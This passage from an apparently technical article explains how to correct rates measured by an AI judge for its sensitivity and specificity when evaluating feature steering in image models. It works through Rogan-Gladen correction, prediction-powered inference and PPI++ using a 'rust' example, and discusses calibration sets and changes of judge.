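Steering therefore added rust in about 600 pairs. The judge detected 540 of them and raised 160 false alarms among the other 400, for a total of 700 positive verdicts. If the judge's specificity had been 0.50, the corrected rate would have been 50 per cent.

The correction can also raise a rate. Suppose the judge flags an off-target change in 10 per cent of pairs, with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95:

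$$\theta = \frac{0.10 + 0.95 - 1}{0.40 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.05}{0.35} \approx 0.14$$

Without correction, the feature would look both more effective and cleaner than it is.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because both the judge's rate and its error rates come from samples. If $n$ is the number of pairs that only the judge rated, and people found the effect in $m_1$ calibration pairs and not in $m_0$, the variance is approximately

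$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $q_0$ is the specificity and $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$. This is the denominator of the correction, also known as *Youden's J*. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1. A judge that says "yes" equally often whether or not there is rust has a $J$ of 0, and no correction can extract information from its answers.

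Suppose people calibrate the judge for all strengths by rating 200 of the 1,000 pairs, drawn at random, instead of 100 at the highest strength. They mark rust as present in 120. The judge does so in 108 of those and in 32 of the other 80, which gives the error rates above. The corrected rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 points. The judge's raw rate has a margin of only 3 points, but it is centred on the wrong value. Rating more images with the judge would barely narrow the corrected rate's margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs that people rated.

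When $J$ is small, a small error in specificity can change the estimate substantially. For off-target change, $J$ is 0.35 and the estimate is 14 per cent, based on a specificity of 0.95. The estimate would be 19 per cent if specificity were 0.97, and zero if it were 0.90. Estimating specificity to within two percentage points takes about 460 pairs in which people found no off-target change. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that 48 calibration items per condition were too few for a precise corrected result.

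### Prediction-powered inference

The 200 human ratings alone give an estimate of 60 per cent, with a margin of about 7 points, which is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction based on the same ratings. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than human ratings alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, however many images the judge rates. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although one judge met it on an easier set of tasks.

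*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the ratings. It measures the judge's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it from the judge's rate elsewhere. In the calibration set, the judge reported rust in 140 pairs and people in 120, so it was 10 points too high, and the corrected rate is $70 - 10 = 60$ per cent. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets:

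$$\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is people's rate on the calibration set, and $p_{\text{cal}}$ and $p_{\text{rest}}$ are the judge's rates on that set and on the remaining pairs. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the judge less influence, and researchers choose the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. The table applies the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the "rust" example.

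| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 70% | ±2.8 points |
| 200 human ratings alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 60% | ±12.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±7.1 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±6.0 points |

PPI++ is slightly more precise than the other three valid methods. The judge's verdicts on the other 800 pairs improve the estimate about as much as 60 more human ratings would. Its advantage over Rogan-Gladen grows as judges become less accurate. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

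Rogan-Gladen is still useful when the calibration set has a different rate of real effects from the rest of the data. Suppose people had rated only pairs at the highest strength and found rust in 90 per cent of them. With the same error rates, the judge would report rust in 85 per cent, which is 5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to the judge's overall rate of 70 per cent and give 75, although the true rate is 60. Rogan-Gladen would still give 60, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same at every strength.

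### Whether error rates carry over

The judge's error rates probably vary with strength, because a trace of rust is easier to miss than a corroded gate. Suppose people see rust in 20 per cent of pairs at the lowest strength, where the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60. The judge then reports rust in 44 per cent of pairs. Correcting that figure with the judge's average sensitivity of 0.90 gives 8 per cent instead of 20. A feature whose effect grows gradually with strength could then seem to switch on more abruptly, because the correction has removed much of its effect at low strengths.

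A judge's error rates can also differ between features. Suppose two features each work in half of all pairs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.60 for "rust" but 0.80 for "frost", because it mistakes other things for frost less often than for rust. It therefore reports rust in 65 per cent of pairs and frost in 55 per cent. If researchers apply the error rates for "rust" to both, they get corrected rates of 50 per cent for "rust" and 30 per cent for "frost". The correction doubles the false difference from 10 points to 20, because it divides by $J$, which is 0.5 for "rust". The same error can occur when researchers compare a feature with a control direction.

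Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with judges of text. Two judges marked biology answers from the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected figures put it 13 points behind. One judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

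Fiedler therefore recommends reporting $J$ for each thing being compared, along with the difference and its confidence interval. But a difference close to zero isn't enough to justify shared error rates. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

A judge's error rates can vary even within one kind of task. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on people's choices between two chatbots' answers. GPT-5.2's $J$ was 0.46 for one pair of chatbots but only 0.14 for two others. The same caution seems warranted with images, because in *VETO* Qwen's agreement with people depended on the editing model.

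### Choosing the calibration set

The calibration set should cover the conditions in which researchers will use the judge. For a single feature, they can randomly draw the same number of prompts at each strength and add zero-strength and control pairs. Two hundred steered pairs give 40 per strength. If 24 of those 40 show rust, the margin of error for sensitivity at that strength is about 12 points, so researchers could detect a large drop but not a small one. Chen and colleagues sketch an extension in which error rates depend on properties of each item. If strength were one of those properties, researchers could use all 200 pairs to estimate how sensitivity changes with strength.

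A study of hundreds of features can't calibrate the judge separately for each one. Researchers can instead group features by what they are supposed to change, such as colour, material, shape or mood, and have people rate several chosen at random from each group. They can use some of these features to estimate the judge's error rates and the others to test whether correcting for those errors brings the judge's results into line with people's. If the remaining difference is larger than sampling error would explain, researchers should not apply the correction to the rest of the group. Human ratings are usually more useful for calibration when they come from the kind of data the judge will assess. In a study of text judges, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), calibration on the target domain did better than calibration carried over from another domain with the same number of labels.

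For a rare off-target change, a purely random sample wastes ratings because it contains few real cases. Checking random samples of flagged and unflagged pairs separately avoids this. If people confirm 57 per cent of the flagged pairs and find a change in 9.5 per cent of the others, the overall rate is

$$0.10 \times 0.57 + 0.90 \times 0.095 \approx 0.14$$

This needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity, but the result applies only to the collection from which the samples came.

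### Changing the judge

A new judge has its own error rates, even if it comes from the same company as the old one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared eight judges on four collections of text judgements. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or versions of a model showed a statistically robust gain. On one collection, a judge with 32 billion parameters was slightly less accurate than one with 1.7 billion, at 76.9 against 77.9 per cent. One of the stronger judges still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

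Suppose researchers replace the "rust" judge with one whose sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity 0.775. The new judge reports rust in 66 per cent of the same 1,000 pairs, compared with 70 per cent for the old one. The corrected rate is still 60 per cent, so the feature hasn't become less effective. Applying the old judge's error rates to the new figure would wrongly give 52 per cent.

As Fiedler points out, researchers can recalibrate a new judge without collecting new human ratings by running it on the pairs that people have already rated. They should do the same after changing the prompt or the way they resize images. If a company hosts the judge and can update it without notice, rerunning part of the calibration set at regular intervals will help detect a change.

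### Dividing the work between the judge and people

Researchers don't have to choose between using the judge for everything and not using it at all. They can give it the clear cases and keep people for the rest. The following procedure combines methods from the studies above, though none of those studies tested it as a whole:

1. Have at least three people rate each pair in a calibration set, blind and with foil labels. If their agreement is below 0.2, revise the question.
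2. Run one of the replacement tests for each question, such as whether rust appeared and whether the gate changed shape. Leave any question that the judge fails to people.
3. Have the judge rate the remaining pairs in both orders, with the proposed label and with a foil label. Count a case as clear only if the verdict on rust is the same in both orders and the judge doesn't report the foil just as readily.
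4. Send people every tie, every pair on which the verdict changed, and all pairs from strengths or feature types where $J$ was low.
5. Have people rate a random sample of the clear cases too, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

The last step matters because a judge can be consistently wrong, as Qwen3.5 Plus was in EditJudgeBias.

Suppose the judge classes 600 of the 900 unrated "rust" pairs as clear cases and reports rust in 420 of them. People rate the other 300 and report rust in 138. They also check 100 of the clear cases, rejecting 4 of the judge's reports of rust and finding 1 case it missed. The judge therefore reported rust 3 times too many per 100 pairs, or about 18 in 600. The corrected total is $420 - 18 + 138 = 540$, or 60 per cent of the 900 pairs. Checking only a sample of the clear cases adds a margin of error of about 3 points, but people rate 400 pairs instead of 900.

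The check corrects the total but not the verdicts on individual images. About 5 per cent of the clear cases are still wrong, and nobody knows which ones. When a mistake about one image would be serious, for example when a feature is meant to keep unwanted content out of a picture, people should look at that image even if the judge's rating is clear.
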